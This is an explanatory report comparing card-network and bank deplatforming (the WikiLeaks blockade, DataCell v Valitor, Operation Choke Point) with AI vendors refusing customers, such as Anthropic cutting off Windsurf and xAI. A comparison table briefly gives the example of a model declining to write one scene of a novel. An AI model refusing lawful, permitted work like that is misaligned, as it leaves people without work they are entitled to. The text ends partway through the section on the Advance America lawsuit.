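# What payment network deplatforming disputes suggest about AI vendors refusing lawful customers

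## How do card payments and AI access work, and who can refuse whom?

A company deplatforms a customer when it withdraws a service because of who the customer is or what the customer does or says. Card networks, banks and payment firms have done this under public scrutiny since at least 2010. They have dropped the publisher WikiLeaks, businesses that a US bank regulator had labelled high-risk, pornography sites and gun sellers, many of them controversial but lawful. Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models now make similar decisions about which customers to accept and how those customers may use the models.

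Card payments and AI access both run through a chain of companies, any of which can refuse service. The customer at the end of the chain often cannot tell which company refused.

### One card payment

Suppose a customer buys a $40 book from an online bookshop and pays by card. The bank that gave her the card is called the issuing bank, or issuer. The bookshop, or merchant, accepts cards through an acquirer, a bank or firm that signs up merchants and is responsible for them to the card network. A payment processor such as PayPal or Stripe often sits between the shop and the acquirer and runs the checkout. The card network, here Mastercard or Visa, connects the issuer and the acquirer and writes the rules for both. When the customer clicks "pay", a request goes from the shop through the processor, the acquirer and the network to the issuer, which approves or declines it. The money later moves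 the other way, and the shop receives the price less a fee.

The bookshop has the least freedom to refuse. Mastercard (2026) requires merchants to accept all valid cards "without discrimination", and makes a partial exception only for sellers such as private clubs, which may serve just their members.

The reader's bank has a little more power to refuse. It may decline a payment because she lacks funds, because her spending pattern suggests fraud, or because she has set a limit herself. It needs Mastercard's written approval to issue a card that works at only some of the shops that take Mastercard. Visa forbids issuers to block every payment to a given place or type of merchant, with exceptions for local regulation and immediate fraud threats. So the bank cannot block all payments to bookshops simply because it dislikes them. It can close the reader's account, but Mastercard requires it to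 give reasonable advance notice.

Acquirers and processors choose their merchants. Before signing the bookshop, an acquirer must check that it is a genuine business and complies with the law. After signing, the acquirer must accept all valid payments that the shop submits under their agreement, so it can refuse the shop mainly by declining to open the account or by closing it. Visa (2024) also requires every acquirer to sort merchants' activities into permitted, conditionally restricted and prohibited. Each acquirer therefore keeps its own list of prohibited trades, and a lawful trade may be on one acquirer's list but not another's. A shop that signs up with a processor must also satisfy the processor's policy.

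The network has the widest power to refuse. Under Rule 5.12.7, Mastercard bars any sale that is illegal or that "in the sole discretion of the Corporation" may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. The rule's examples include images of non-consensual sex and any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable. The June 2026 edition extends the rule to AI-generated images and unauthorised synthetic depictions of real people, neither of which was mentioned in the edition a year earlier.

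### How a network's rule reaches a shop with no network contract

The bookshop has no contract with Mastercard or Visa. Visa says its rules govern its financial institution clients, and it refers merchants to their acquirer agreements for further requirements. The network's requirements apply to the shop through its agreement with its acquirer.

Mastercard requires acquirers to write the substance of its merchant rules, including Rule 5.12.7, into every merchant agreement, and holds the acquirer responsible if a merchant breaks them. Visa requires the merchant to agree to follow the Visa Rules and acknowledge Visa's right to limit or end the merchant's agreement with the acquirer. If Visa bars a merchant, the acquirer must stop processing its Visa payments by the date Visa sets.

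For a breach of Rule 5.12.7, Mastercard may charge the acquirer $200,000 for each merchant involved, or $2,500 a day if the acquirer can prove that the practice began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. The daily charges would reach $200,000 at 80 days, so the daily rate is a discount for catching the problem early. Mastercard can also order an audit of the acquirer at the acquirer's expense. Few small merchants bring in enough fees to justify that risk, so an acquirer that receives a notice has good reason to make the merchant comply or drop it, even if it disagrees with Mastercard's reading of the rule. The acquirer may ask a Mastercard executive to review the charge, but the rules on such charges don't give the merchant that right.

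The chain is longer when a marketplace takes cards on behalf of outside sellers. The marketplace must have a contract with each seller, and Mastercard requires it to check that their sales are legal and conducted "in an ethical manner". Someone selling second-hand books through such a site is three contracts away from the network whose standards she must meet.

### Category codes and the list of terminated merchants

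The card industry can treat whole groups of merchants differently partly because each merchant has a merchant category code, a four-digit number for its main line of business. The acquirer assigns the code, which is sent with every payment. Code 7995, for instance, covers gambling.

Networks use the codes to attach extra requirements to particular trades. Mastercard requires online gambling merchants to post a notice that internet gambling may be unlawful in some places. It also requires acquirers to get written consent before taking on certain new airlines, cruise lines and other merchants that collect money long before they deliver. An issuer normally may not decline a payment solely because of the merchant's type, though it may consider the type along with other factors. Issuers of cards for minors are an exception and may block whole categories.

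The other is a shared blacklist. Mastercard's is called MATCH (Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants), and Visa runs a counterpart for merchants that an acquirer has terminated for cause. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), an acquirer must search MATCH before it signs a merchant. If it later ends the relationship and has reason to believe that one of the listed grounds applies, it must add the merchant within five days. Most of the grounds concern fraud, insolvency, weak data security or crime, but a broader one covers breaches of Mastercard's standards, including the chapter that contains Rule 5.12.7. Mastercard can also list a merchant itself for breaking that rule. A lawful seller whose goods the network objects to may therefore be listed alongside merchants terminated for fraud.

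A MATCH listing covers a firm's owners as well as the firm. The system compares owners' names, telephone numbers, home addresses and dates of birth, so a bookseller who closes one company and opens another will probably still appear in a search. Entries last five years. Mastercard gives two grounds for earlier removal: the acquirer listed the merchant by mistake, or the merchant has since fixed a data-security failing. A seller who has only stopped stocking the offending goods meets neither. A listing is formally a warning rather than a ban, since Mastercard says an acquirer may take on a listed merchant, but the acquirer knows it will be responsible for what the merchant does next.

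### One AI request

The AI industry has a similar chain, which *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, divides into four layers: chips, cloud computing, foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build on) and applications. The proposal argues for a legal duty on vendors to treat similar customers alike, which influences its account of the market but not its description of the layers.

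For example, a paralegal might ask a legal research tool to summarise a contract. Her firm bought the tool from a start-up that does not own a model. The start-up sends her text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, to a model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It may buy that access directly from the developer or from a cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, that sells the developer's model. The model produces the summary, and the start-up's software shows it to the paralegal.

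The developer can close the start-up's account, use a usage policy (published rules that customers accept by contract) to limit what the start-up does, or train the model to decline certain requests. The cloud platform can cut off its own customers. The start-up can refuse to serve the law firm, or add filters stricter than the developer's. The paralegal, like the bookshop, may have no contract with the company whose decision affects her most.

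Anthropic has already used this power against both direct and indirect customers. Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding assistant, relied on Anthropic's model Claude. When reports emerged that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, and its executives said openly that they did not want to help their main competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also sold a rival coding assistant. Anthropic later restricted the use of its models by xAI, another competitor, which used them through the coding tool Cursor. xAI was Cursor's customer, so Anthropic blocked it much as a card network bars a merchant through the merchant's bank.

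A card network learns the bookshop's name, location and category code and the amount of the sale, but usually not which book the reader bought. An AI model has to process the full text of a request to answer it, so a refusal can depend on the content itself. A card network also needs an acquirer to carry out its decision, while an AI developer that sells directly can act alone. No AI vendor has a duty comparable to the duty to honour all cards.

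The market is concentrated among a few AI developers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic took 40 per cent of spending on API access in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Customers can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, an option that card payments lack. The maker of such a model cannot cut off users who have already downloaded it, although some makers, including Meta, attach licence terms for large users.

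### Refusing a customer, a use or a request

Both industries refuse at three levels, and arguments about deplatforming often confuse them.

| Level | In card payments | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refusal | An acquirer closes the bookshop's account. | Anthropic ends Windsurf's access to Claude. |
| Use restriction | The bookshop keeps its account but may not sell one kind of image. | A vendor accepts an advertising agency but bars it from writing election messages. |
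| Request refusal | An issuer declines one $40 payment. | A model declines to write one scene of a novel and helps with the rest. |

Some rows match more closely than others. An issuer that declines a payment is usually worried about money or fraud, and the reader can try another card. A model declines a scene because of what the novelist wants to write. The harm to the customer also differs by level. Losing an account can stop a business, while a declined request may delay the customer by a few minutes, unless their daily work depends on that request.

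### Who counts as a lawful customer

A lawful customer is a person or organisation whose business and intended use of a service break no law that applies to them. Working out which laws apply can be difficult.

A business may be lawful in one country but not another, such as an online casino that is licensed at home but breaks the law where a player lives. Mastercard requires a sale to comply with the law applicable to the acquirer, the issuer, the merchant, the cardholder, the card and Mastercard itself. Visa, as a US company, must observe US sanctions wherever it operates. A merchant can therefore obey every law of its own country and still not meet these requirements.

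Others are lawful but prone to fraud or disputes. Visa tracks these through a ratio based on fraud reports and disputed payments. According to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026), a merchant enters Visa's monitoring programme above 1.5 per cent, while an acquirer is "above standard" at 0.5 per cent and "excessive" at 0.7 per cent. A merchant at 1.2 per cent is therefore within its own limit but pushes its acquirer's average towards the acquirer's lower limits, which gives the acquirer a reason to drop it that has nothing to do with what it sells or believes.

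The third difficulty is that a lawful business can use a service unlawfully. If the bookshop lets an unlicensed pharmacy run its card sales through the shop's account, the industry calls this transaction laundering, which is one of the grounds for a MATCH listing. Similarly, a legitimate security firm might use an AI model to break into a network it has no permission to test. A vendor that can see this use need not judge the whole customer by it, but one that sees only the account has to guess how the customer is using the model.

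### Why accounts close

Debanking means closing a customer's bank or payment account, or refusing to open one, often without giving a reason. *Understanding Debanking* (Anthony, 2026), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, sorts account closures into four types.

- Governmental: officials press the institution to close the account. They may do so directly, by anything from a letter to a court order, or indirectly, by making the customer too costly to serve.
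- Operational: the institution decides for itself that the customer is no longer worth having, because of repeated overdrafts, a broken contract, bad publicity or a change of strategy.
- Political: the institution closes the account solely because of the customer's politics.
- Religious: it does so solely because of the customer's religion.

Anthony concludes that governmental closures are the main problem and that political and religious closures are close to non-existent. He cites a Reuters review of 8,361 complaints about closed accounts, of which only 35 contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because confidentiality rules often stop banks from explaining a closure, so customers often can't report the reason.

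Anthony's definitions also skew the result. He acknowledges that the types overlap. A bank that drops a customer because anti-money-laundering checks cost too much is making a business decision, but he classifies the case as governmental because the cost comes from the law. He also classifies the closure of more than 300 accounts linked to the Trump Organization after the Capitol riot of January 2021 as probably governmental, because investigations were under way at the time. A reader who required evidence that an official had actually requested a closure would count fewer governmental cases. Cases involving public protest are also hard to classify. When a bank drops a client because customers object, Anthony calls the decision operational if they object to the client's business and political if they object solely to its political affiliation.

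For a comparison with AI vendors, the useful distinction is between governmental closures, which officials push a company to make, and operational closures, which a company chooses to make.

Informal government pressure is when officials use letters, hints or threats, without a law or formal order, to make a private company drop a customer. Anthony's governmental type is broader because it also includes court orders and the ordinary cost of regulation. His example of letters from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, fits the narrower definition well. The FDIC asked banks to "pause" activity involving crypto-assets, but did not say when the pause would end and did not follow up. Anthony argues that the banks had little choice but to treat the letters as orders to stop.

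Reputation risk is the danger that serving a customer will harm a company's public standing, as distinct from the danger of financial loss or legal liability. Companies can act on this concern without outside pressure, and Mastercard wrote its own reputation rule, Rule 5.12.7. Bank supervisors have also marked banks down for the bad publicity that a lawful client might bring, a practice that a US rule of April 2026 addresses. Supervisors can use reputation risk to put informal pressure on a bank, and if the bank then closes an account, the closure may look to the customer exactly like the bank's own choice.

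## What happened when payment companies cut off WikiLeaks?

WikiLeaks is a non-profit organisation that publishes confidential documents and relies largely on donations. In April 2010 it released footage of a US helicopter attack that killed two Reuters journalists in Baghdad, and over the following months it published nearly half a million secret US military files from Iraq and Afghanistan. *Assange* (Satter, 2011), an Associated Press report, recounts that US officials protested that these releases put lives at risk. According to the report, the financial pressure began only in late November, when WikiLeaks started to publish about 250,000 State Department cables.

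PayPal was the first to cut off WikiLeaks, notifying the Wau Holland Foundation, a small German foundation that collected its donations, on Friday 3 December (American Banker, *MasterCard, Other Payments Companies Cut Off WikiLeaks*). Mastercard followed on Monday. The same day PostFinance, the financial arm of the Swiss post, shut the account of WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange (Satter and Lawless, 2010, *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks*). Visa Europe suspended payments on Tuesday, after London police had arrested Assange over alleged sex offences in Sweden unrelated to the cables. Bank of America and Western Union also stopped handling donations.

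PayPal and Mastercard both called the decision to block a particular merchant a one-off. Zilvinas Bareisis, a payments analyst, told American Banker that policing merchants seemed more like the acquirer's job and that it was unusual for a network to step in. He could recall one precedent, a Russian music site accused of breaking copyright law.

### The reasons the companies gave

The payment companies all cited possible illegality, but no court had found any. Daly (2014) notes in *Internet Privatization, WikiLeaks, and Free Expression* that no injunction or other legal measure forced them to act.

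PayPal gave two explanations in two days. Its vice-president Osama Bedier told a conference in Paris that the company had acted on a State Department letter, but RNZ's *PayPal says it cut WikiLeaks on US advice* (2010) reported that the department's spokesman, Philip Crowley, denied the government had written to PayPal. John Muller, PayPal's general counsel, then corrected Bedier. He wrote in *Updated Statement about WikiLeaks from PayPal General Counsel, John Muller* that the letter was addressed to WikiLeaks, that the department had made it public on 27 November, and that no government body had contacted PayPal. PayPal's policy barred customers who encourage or facilitate illegal activity. Muller's argument relied on probable lawbreaking by the leakers, since he said WikiLeaks urged people to leak secret files, which was "likely a violation of law by the source".

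Mastercard went further and said WikiLeaks itself was engaged in illegal activity. Techdirt's *Freedom Of Expression Is Priceless... For Everything Else, There's Mastercard* (2010) quotes Mastercard's spokesman citing a rule against "directly or indirectly engaging in or facilitating any action that is illegal".

Visa Europe suspended payments to WikiLeaks without finding that it had broken Visa's rules. While it investigated, it commissioned the payments firm Teller to look into the organisation's fundraising arm, Sunshine Press. Teller's lawyers found no breach of Visa's rules or Icelandic law, and Teller offered to process the payments if Visa agreed. Visa kept the block in place until it had finished its own inquiry, according to Salon's *Private, Visa-funded inquiry finds no WikiLeaks crimes in Iceland* (2011). Nearly two years later, Visa was still defending the decision, citing legal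 advice that it would not publish, according to Crikey's *Financial giants use McClelland statements to blockade WikiLeaks* (2012).

The companies also had a commercial reason. Thomas McCrohan, an equity analyst, told American Banker that they feared funding an illegal enterprise and weren't making much money from WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks' supporters pointed out that Visa and Mastercard still processed payments for the Ku Klux Klan and the far-right British National Party.

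### Contact with US officials

Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the US Senate's homeland security committee, publicly asked companies to stop serving WikiLeaks. Tableau, which supplied software for displaying the cables, cited his request when it withdrew. Lieberman later praised the companies that had cut WikiLeaks off as "good corporate citizens".

There is less evidence of government pressure on the payment companies. A Visa spokesman told AFP that the decision was Visa's own and that he knew of no government pressure, according to Capital Business' *Visa cuts off payments to WikiLeaks* (2010). WikiLeaks said that Mastercard had admitted, in filings with European regulators, to discussing the suspension with staff of Lieberman's committee and its House counterpart. American Banker's *WikiLeaks Blames U.S. Lawmakers for Visa/MasterCard Blockade* could not establish from those filings whether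 the talks came before the cut-off, and so could have prompted it, or after. The campaign group EPIC asked the FBI and the Justice Department for records of any contact with Visa, Mastercard and PayPal about lists of WikiLeaks donors. It received no documents and sued in January 2012.

Officials had a formal way to stop the payments, but the US Treasury declined to use it. On 12 January 2011, Peter King, chair of the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked the Treasury to put WikiLeaks and Assange on its sanctions list, which would have barred people and companies under US jurisdiction from dealing with them, according to the committee's *King Calls on Treasury Secretary Geithner to Act to Disrupt WikiLeaks* (2011). The Treasury refused within days. The Hill's *Treasury* quotes a spokesperson saying "we do not have evidence at this time" that either met the criteria.

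As of October 2011, neither WikiLeaks nor any of its staff had been charged over the publications, although a US grand jury was investigating. (US prosecutors charged Assange years later, and in 2024 he pleaded guilty to one conspiracy count.) The payment companies were therefore free to resume service in early 2011 but chose not to. The record includes public pressure from a senator and a public accusation from the State Department, but no evidence that an official asked Visa, Mastercard or PayPal to act before they did.

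### How much money WikiLeaks lost

The best-known figures come from WikiLeaks, which had an interest in reporting large losses. It claimed that the block had cut its revenue by 95 per cent and cost it more than $20 million. In November 2012 Assange put the loss at about $50 million. VINnews reported that DataCell, the Icelandic data-hosting company that took card donations for WikiLeaks, said it had been handling about €70,000 a day just before the cut-off. DataCell had also been harmed by the block and was suing for compensation. The AFP report *WikiLeaks delays complaint against Visa, Mastercard* (2011) gave WikiLeaks' own estimate of the daily loss as €130,000, nearly twice DataCell's figure.

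The Wau Holland Foundation's accounts allow a partial check, though the foundation raised money for WikiLeaks and was not a neutral auditor. Computerworld New Zealand's *WikiLeaks donations barely enough to keep servers running* puts donations to the foundation for WikiLeaks at more than €1.3 million in 2010, €139,400 in 2011 and almost €69,000 in 2012. Compared with 2010, donations were about 89 per cent lower in 2011 and 95 per cent lower in 2012.

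But 2010 was an unusual baseline. About €500,000 of that year's donations arrived in December, just after the first cables came out, according to Deseret News' *German foundation paid WikiLeaks $585,000 in 2010*. Donations averaged roughly €73,000 a month over the other eleven months and about €12,000 a month in 2011, a fall of about 84 per cent. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway as public attention faded.

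The larger claims about lost donations depend on donations staying at their December peak for years. At €70,000 a day, the foundation would have received about €65 million over the 31 months of the card block, about fifty times what it collected in all of 2010.

On 24 October 2011 Assange announced that WikiLeaks, which had about 20 employees, would stop publishing in order to raise money. He said it needed $3.5 million to keep going into 2013. It raised far less than that through the foundation, but it resumed publishing. The foundation's accounts for 2012 show more than €178,000 spent on work such as reviewing and preparing documents, including more than five million emails from the intelligence firm Stratfor.

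### Workarounds

WikiLeaks' website survived the loss of its hosting company fairly easily because supporters copied it onto other servers. Replacing the card networks was harder. Xipwire, a small mobile-payments firm, offered to collect donations, and WikiLeaks tried auctions and donations by mobile phone. At the October 2011 press conference, Assange listed the digital-money firm Ukash as a new option, but Ukash told Finextra that it had not yet decided (*WikiLeaks ceases publishing to fight financial blockade as funds dwindle*). WikiLeaks also accepted Bitcoin, a digital currency that donors can send without a bank or card network.

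Bank transfers worked best at first. About €400,000 of the money donated in December 2010 came that way, four times what the PayPal account received in the four days before it closed. While the cables were front-page news, donors who cared enough found another way to give. Far fewer did so once interest had faded, and someone who would give $25 by card may not fill in an international transfer form.

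Intermediary foundations let donors pay by card again. In July 2012 WikiLeaks announced that it could receive Visa and Mastercard donations through a French payment gateway, a service that passes card payments from a website to an acquirer. That December a new US charity, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, began collecting donations for several organisations and passing the money on. Its *Ten days and almost $120,000* put WikiLeaks's share at nearly $60,000, about half the total. The Wau Holland Foundation had collected about $89,000 for WikiLeaks in the whole of 2012. Ten days of launch publicity don't represent a normal year, but many people evidently still wanted to give and had lacked an easy way to do it. Other refused customers have had very different success in finding substitutes.

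### DataCell v Valitor

DataCell briefly got around the block in 2011. In June it signed an agreement with Valitor, an Icelandic acquirer formerly called Visa Iceland, to process card payments. Valitor tested and certified the gateway, opened it in July and closed it almost at once. A Visa spokesperson told Silicon UK (*Visa Blocks WikiLeaks Payments Again*) that an acquirer had "briefly accepted payments" for a site linked to WikiLeaks and that the suspension remained in place. According to DataCell, Valitor said that the international card companies had ordered the closure and that processing donations to WikiLeaks broke the terms of their agreement.

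DataCell sued Valitor for breach of contract. In July 2012 the Reykjavik District Court ordered Valitor to reopen the gateway within two weeks or pay 800,000 kronur a day. Valitor appealed, and on 24 April 2013 the Supreme Court upheld the order and the daily penalty, then worth about $6,800. According to American Banker's *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*, the court held that Valitor's refusal "shall be considered baseless" and that it had to open a payment portal "in accordance with its cooperation agreement" with DataCell.

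The ruling rested on the agreement that Valitor had signed, though Assange called it a victory for free speech. If Valitor had turned DataCell away at the outset, there would have been no contract to enforce, so the ruling did not give other controversial publishers a right to an account. It also did not bind the companies that had imposed the block. After the first judgment, the Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks scores big win against Visa* noted that Visa and Mastercard might still refuse to let their cardholders donate.

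Both networks eventually gave way. DataCell's lawyer said Visa Europe had promised in writing not to obstruct the payments, according to American Banker's *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court Ruling*, and Valitor said Mastercard had given it the go-ahead. DataCell announced in July 2013 that card donations had resumed. PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America still refused them. A start-up that resells access to another company's AI model could end up in Valitor's position, bound by contract to serve a customer its own supplier had told it to drop.

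### The complaint and the resolution in Europe

In July 2011, DataCell and WikiLeaks also complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, that the card companies had acted as a cartel or abused a dominant position. emptywheel's *The WikiLeaks Suit against Visa and MasterCard* (2011) quotes an allegation in the complaint that the networks had barred acquirers from dealing with DataCell even if it dropped WikiLeaks.

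In November 2012 the Commission announced its preliminary view that an infringement was unlikely. As Daly explains, the Commission did not need to decide whether the companies formed a cartel or dominated the market, because it did not think that their conduct harmed competition. DataCell could go on processing payments for its other customers, and even if it left the market, enough rivals would remain. The Commission also thought that the companies probably had an objective justification, which was to avoid criminal liability or "harm to the schemes' brands". It therefore treated reputation risk as a possible defence for networks that together handled roughly 95 per cent of Europe's credit card transactions. Competition law is concerned with whether a market still works, and losing one customer rarely prevents that.

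The European Parliament had taken a different view a week earlier, on 20 November, when it adopted a resolution on card, internet and mobile payments. The Swedish Pirate Party member Christian Engström tied one of its paragraphs to the WikiLeaks affair. WL Central's *European Parliament votes to protect WikiLeaks* (2012), an account from a site that supported the organisation, quotes the call for "objective rules describing the circumstances and procedures" under which card networks may refuse a business. Such rules might have given DataCell a reason for being refused and a way to appeal. But Finextra's *MEPs call for common card fees* describes the resolution as non-legislative, so it created no right that a refused customer could use. The following May, EDRi's *Iceland's Supreme Court lifted the financial blocking of Wikileaks* (2013) reported that the Commission still allowed the block.

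### Damages after eight years

The Supreme Court's order came more than two years after Visa and Mastercard had stopped the donations. It imposed a daily penalty only if Valitor kept refusing, and awarded nothing for the time already lost. The delay was especially costly for WikiLeaks because its donations followed the news. About 40 per cent of the foundation's 2010 income arrived in the month after the first cables were published, so a working card gateway was worth far more in December 2010 than in July 2013.

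DataCell and Sunshine Press therefore had to bring a separate claim for damages. They asked for 9 billion kronur, including about €50 million for lost donations, according to WL Central's *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK* (2013). Valitor disputed the losses, and in 2015 the two sides were still arguing over what the claimants' annual accounts showed. Nobody could know what donors would have given, and the delay made the estimate harder to test.

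On 24 April 2019, six years after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Reykjavik District Court ordered Valitor to pay 1.2 billion kronur, about 13 per cent of the sum claimed. Valitor could still appeal. Arion Bank's *Based on the conclusion of the District Court in a case* (2019), a notice to investors from Valitor's parent company, explains that a former shareholder in Valitor had agreed to bear part of any damages. The judgment was against Valitor alone, so Visa and Mastercard did not have to pay anything.

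## What did Operation Choke Point do, and who applied the pressure?

Operation Choke Point left thousands of pages of internal documents, whereas little evidence has emerged of what US officials said in private to the companies that cut off WikiLeaks. The US Justice Department began the campaign in 2013 against banks that moved money for fraudulent merchants, and critics accused it of driving lawful businesses out of the banking system. Congressional staff, government auditors and a group of lenders who sued all obtained officials' emails but drew different conclusions from them.

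### Stopping fraud at the bank

The Justice Department worried about merchants that cheated customers, and many of these merchants collected payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US system for transfers between bank accounts, rather than by card. Once a customer has given out her account details, the merchant's bank can withdraw payments directly from her account. Merchants often use ACH through a third-party payment processor, which may collect for thousands of them. The bank knows the processor but may know little about the merchants it serves.

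In November 2012, lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Division proposed investigating banks and payment processors, according to *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015), an audit by the bank regulator's Office of Inspector General. The lawyers believed that some banks knew about merchants' fraud or ignored warning signs. If a bank dropped one bad processor, every dishonest merchant using that processor would lose access to that bank at once.

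The proposal also relied on banks' fear of an investigation. *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), a staff report from the Republican-led House Oversight Committee, quotes the proposal's prediction that banks would be "sensitive" to the risk and "scrutinize immediately" their relationships with processors. The department could therefore change banks' behaviour without bringing a case.

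Between February and August 2013 the department issued 60 administrative subpoenas, which are demands for documents that an agency can make without a judge's approval. Twenty went to banks that the FDIC supervised. The department relied on a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud "affecting a federally insured financial institution". Congress had passed it after a wave of savings bank failures, mainly to protect banks from fraud. The department argued that serving a fraudulent merchant also affected a bank by exposing it to risk. It conceded in one internal memo that the banks under investigation "have not suffered any actual losses". The committee's staff called this reading a distortion of the law.

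The department's first case was against Four Oaks Bank. The complaint, dated January 2014, alleged that about 97 per cent of the merchants one processor served through the bank were internet payday lenders. A payday loan is a small, short-term loan that the borrower promises to repay from their next wage, usually with a fixed fee. According to the complaint, the online loans often carried annual rates of 400 to 1,800 per cent, far above most states' legal limits. A lender could therefore operate legally in its own state but break the law by lending to a borrower in another. The bank settled for $1.2 million and accepted a consent order, according to JD Supra's *Operation Choke Point Under Fire*.

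In a later case of plainer fraud, CommerceWest Bank in California settled in March 2015 after letting a processor take millions of dollars from consumers without their permission, despite warnings from other banks. Saunders (2015), who testified to Congress for several consumer groups, defended the operation because many fraudsters depend on banks and processors to reach consumers' accounts, and urged the Justice Department to do more.

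By July 2015 the department had sued three banks and had told most of the institutions it subpoenaed that it had finished with them. The argument over Choke Point is mostly about the banks it did not sue and the customers those banks dropped.

### How an example list became a blacklist

The list at the centre of that argument predated the operation. In the summer of 2011 the FDIC's journal *Supervisory Insights* published an article on the risks of payment processors, with a table of 30 kinds of merchant "associated with high-risk activities". The table included plainly illegal businesses, such as Ponzi schemes, alongside lawful ones, such as coin dealers, dating services, and sellers of firearms, ammunition and tobacco. It also listed pornography and payday loans. The article gave no reason for any individual entry, and the journal did not set official policy.

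FDIC staff told the auditors that they had only meant to give examples of merchants that the payments industry already linked to fraud. The auditors checked this against the policies of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Amazon, eBay and Google. For all 30 categories except government grants and coin dealers, at least one of the six companies treated the merchants as high-risk or refused them. The FDIC had therefore largely repeated private companies' judgements, but a bank had more reason to worry about them when they came from its supervisor.

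A shorter version of the list then entered formal guidance. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s Involvement in “Operation Choke Point”* (2014), a second staff report, traces the drafting through internal emails. The first draft, in June 2011, named no industries. That November, according to the committee's staff, the FDIC's acting chairman, Martin Gruenberg, told FDIC staff to expand and emphasise the list. One official wanted it on the cover page because otherwise "the reader may not get the message". A December draft included a statement that some of the activities "might be legitimate" and advice that banks judge each relationship on its facts. The FDIC removed both before sending the guidance letter to banks in January 2012.

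The Justice Department attached this guidance to many of its subpoenas. A footnote in the guidance had ten entries, including payday loans, pornography and online firearms sales. Department employees told the auditors they attached the guidance to explain the risks and help banks find the right documents. But a bank that received it with a federal subpoena could easily conclude that clients in those trades had attracted the investigation. At least two compliance training companies also copied the FDIC's categories into their materials, which spread the label to bank staff who may never have read the article.

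The auditors interviewed executives at 18 banks who knew of the original article. Those at 14 banks said it had not given them the impression that the FDIC discouraged business with the listed merchants, while those at the other four thought it had. But a bank that received the shorter list with a subpoena had more cause for alarm than one that had only read the article. In July 2014 the FDIC removed the lists from the article and its guidance, saying they had led to misunderstandings.

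### Pressure over one payday lender

The auditors and the committee's staff both documented a case in the FDIC's Chicago region. In late 2012 an examiner noticed that one bank had an unusually high rate of returned ACH payments, nearly all from a payday lender. Examiners visited the bank in December and recommended some improvements, but found that it had reasonable controls against fraud.

The regional office decided to get the bank out of the business anyway. On a call in February 2013, an FDIC supervisor told the bank's executives that the main concern was reputation risk, because the lender had an "F" rating from the Better Business Bureau, a private body that grades companies. Right after the call, he wrote to a colleague that the rating was the FDIC's best argument, since the bank was legally entitled to keep the client and was managing it reasonably. A week later, the regional director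 wrote to the bank's board that the FDIC had "generally found that activities related to payday lending are unacceptable" for an insured bank.

The bank held out until June. A consultant it hired found no significant financial, legal or reputation risk, but the bank then stopped processing the lender's payments while continuing to provide it with other services. The supervisor told a colleague that they were succeeding through "moral persuasion" and that "from a legal perspective we don't have much of a position, if any". The state regulator had no objection to the client.

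The informal government pressure is documented in this case. The bank wanted to keep a customer, and officials knew they had little legal basis for objecting, but the bank gave in.

### Where the two official accounts conflict

The House Oversight Committee's staff concluded that the FDIC had deliberately targeted lawful industries and had "actively partnered" with the Justice Department. The FDIC Office of Inspector General called the agency's role in the operation "inconsequential".

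The committee's evidence for a partnership included a Justice Department proposal that named the FDIC as a partner agency, and a joking email in which an FDIC lawyer called the operation "our DOJ/Spike Lee Joint". The auditors found that the two FDIC lawyers most involved had recorded about 50 hours on the operation between them, and that the FDIC had not helped to design it or choose who received subpoenas. The accounts also conflict on whether the lawyers used the Justice Department's database of subpoenaed documents. The committee's staff wrote that the lawyers used it for months. The lawyers told the auditors that a superior had ordered them not to open it, and the auditors relied on their word.

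The committee's staff and the auditors both read hostile emails about payday lending. The director of the FDIC's Atlanta region wrote that he "literally cannot stand" it. Another official wanted the FDIC chairman's letters to Congress to mention pornography whenever they discussed payday lenders, to convey how unsavoury the businesses were. The committee's staff attributed the officials' actions to personal animus, while the auditors concluded that officials had acted on a "widely-held understanding" that the FDIC's leaders disfavoured such business.

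Both explanations can be true, since officials may personally share their agency's dislike of an industry. The auditors' version is hardly more reassuring, because it suggests the pressure came from the agency's culture rather than from a few hostile individuals. Three of the six regional directors told the auditors they had sensed an expectation from Washington to discourage banks from helping payday lenders, while the other three had not.

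The FDIC had acted against payday lending long before Choke Point. In February 2006 it wrote to the 11 banks it supervised that still made payday loans, calling the risks unacceptable, and by August all 11 had stopped. It also acted against three banks that offered loans against expected tax refunds, a product that was not on the 2011 list. To build a case against one of them, it sent hundreds of examiners on simultaneous, unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states. All three banks had stopped offering the loans by April 2012.

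The auditors reviewed 23 banks, hand-picked from more than 4,000, and found no pressure on them to drop any listed merchant except payday lenders. Their finding doesn't rule out pressure on other banks. The committee's staff described agreements between banks and FDIC regional offices, and bank policies written under FDIC consent orders. Some of these documents prohibited payment processing for gun sellers, and others called loans to them "undesirable". The staff did not report how many such documents there were. The evidence of direct pressure is therefore strong for payday lenders and much weaker for other lawful trades.

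### What the lawsuit added

In June 2014 the payday lender Advance America and a trade association sued the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They argued that the regulators had labeled their trade disreputable and caused them to lose their bank accounts without a fair process. Judge Gladys Kessler let that claim proceed, JD Supra reported. Under US law, plaintiffs making such a claim must show that a damaging official label also caused them to lose a legal right or status.

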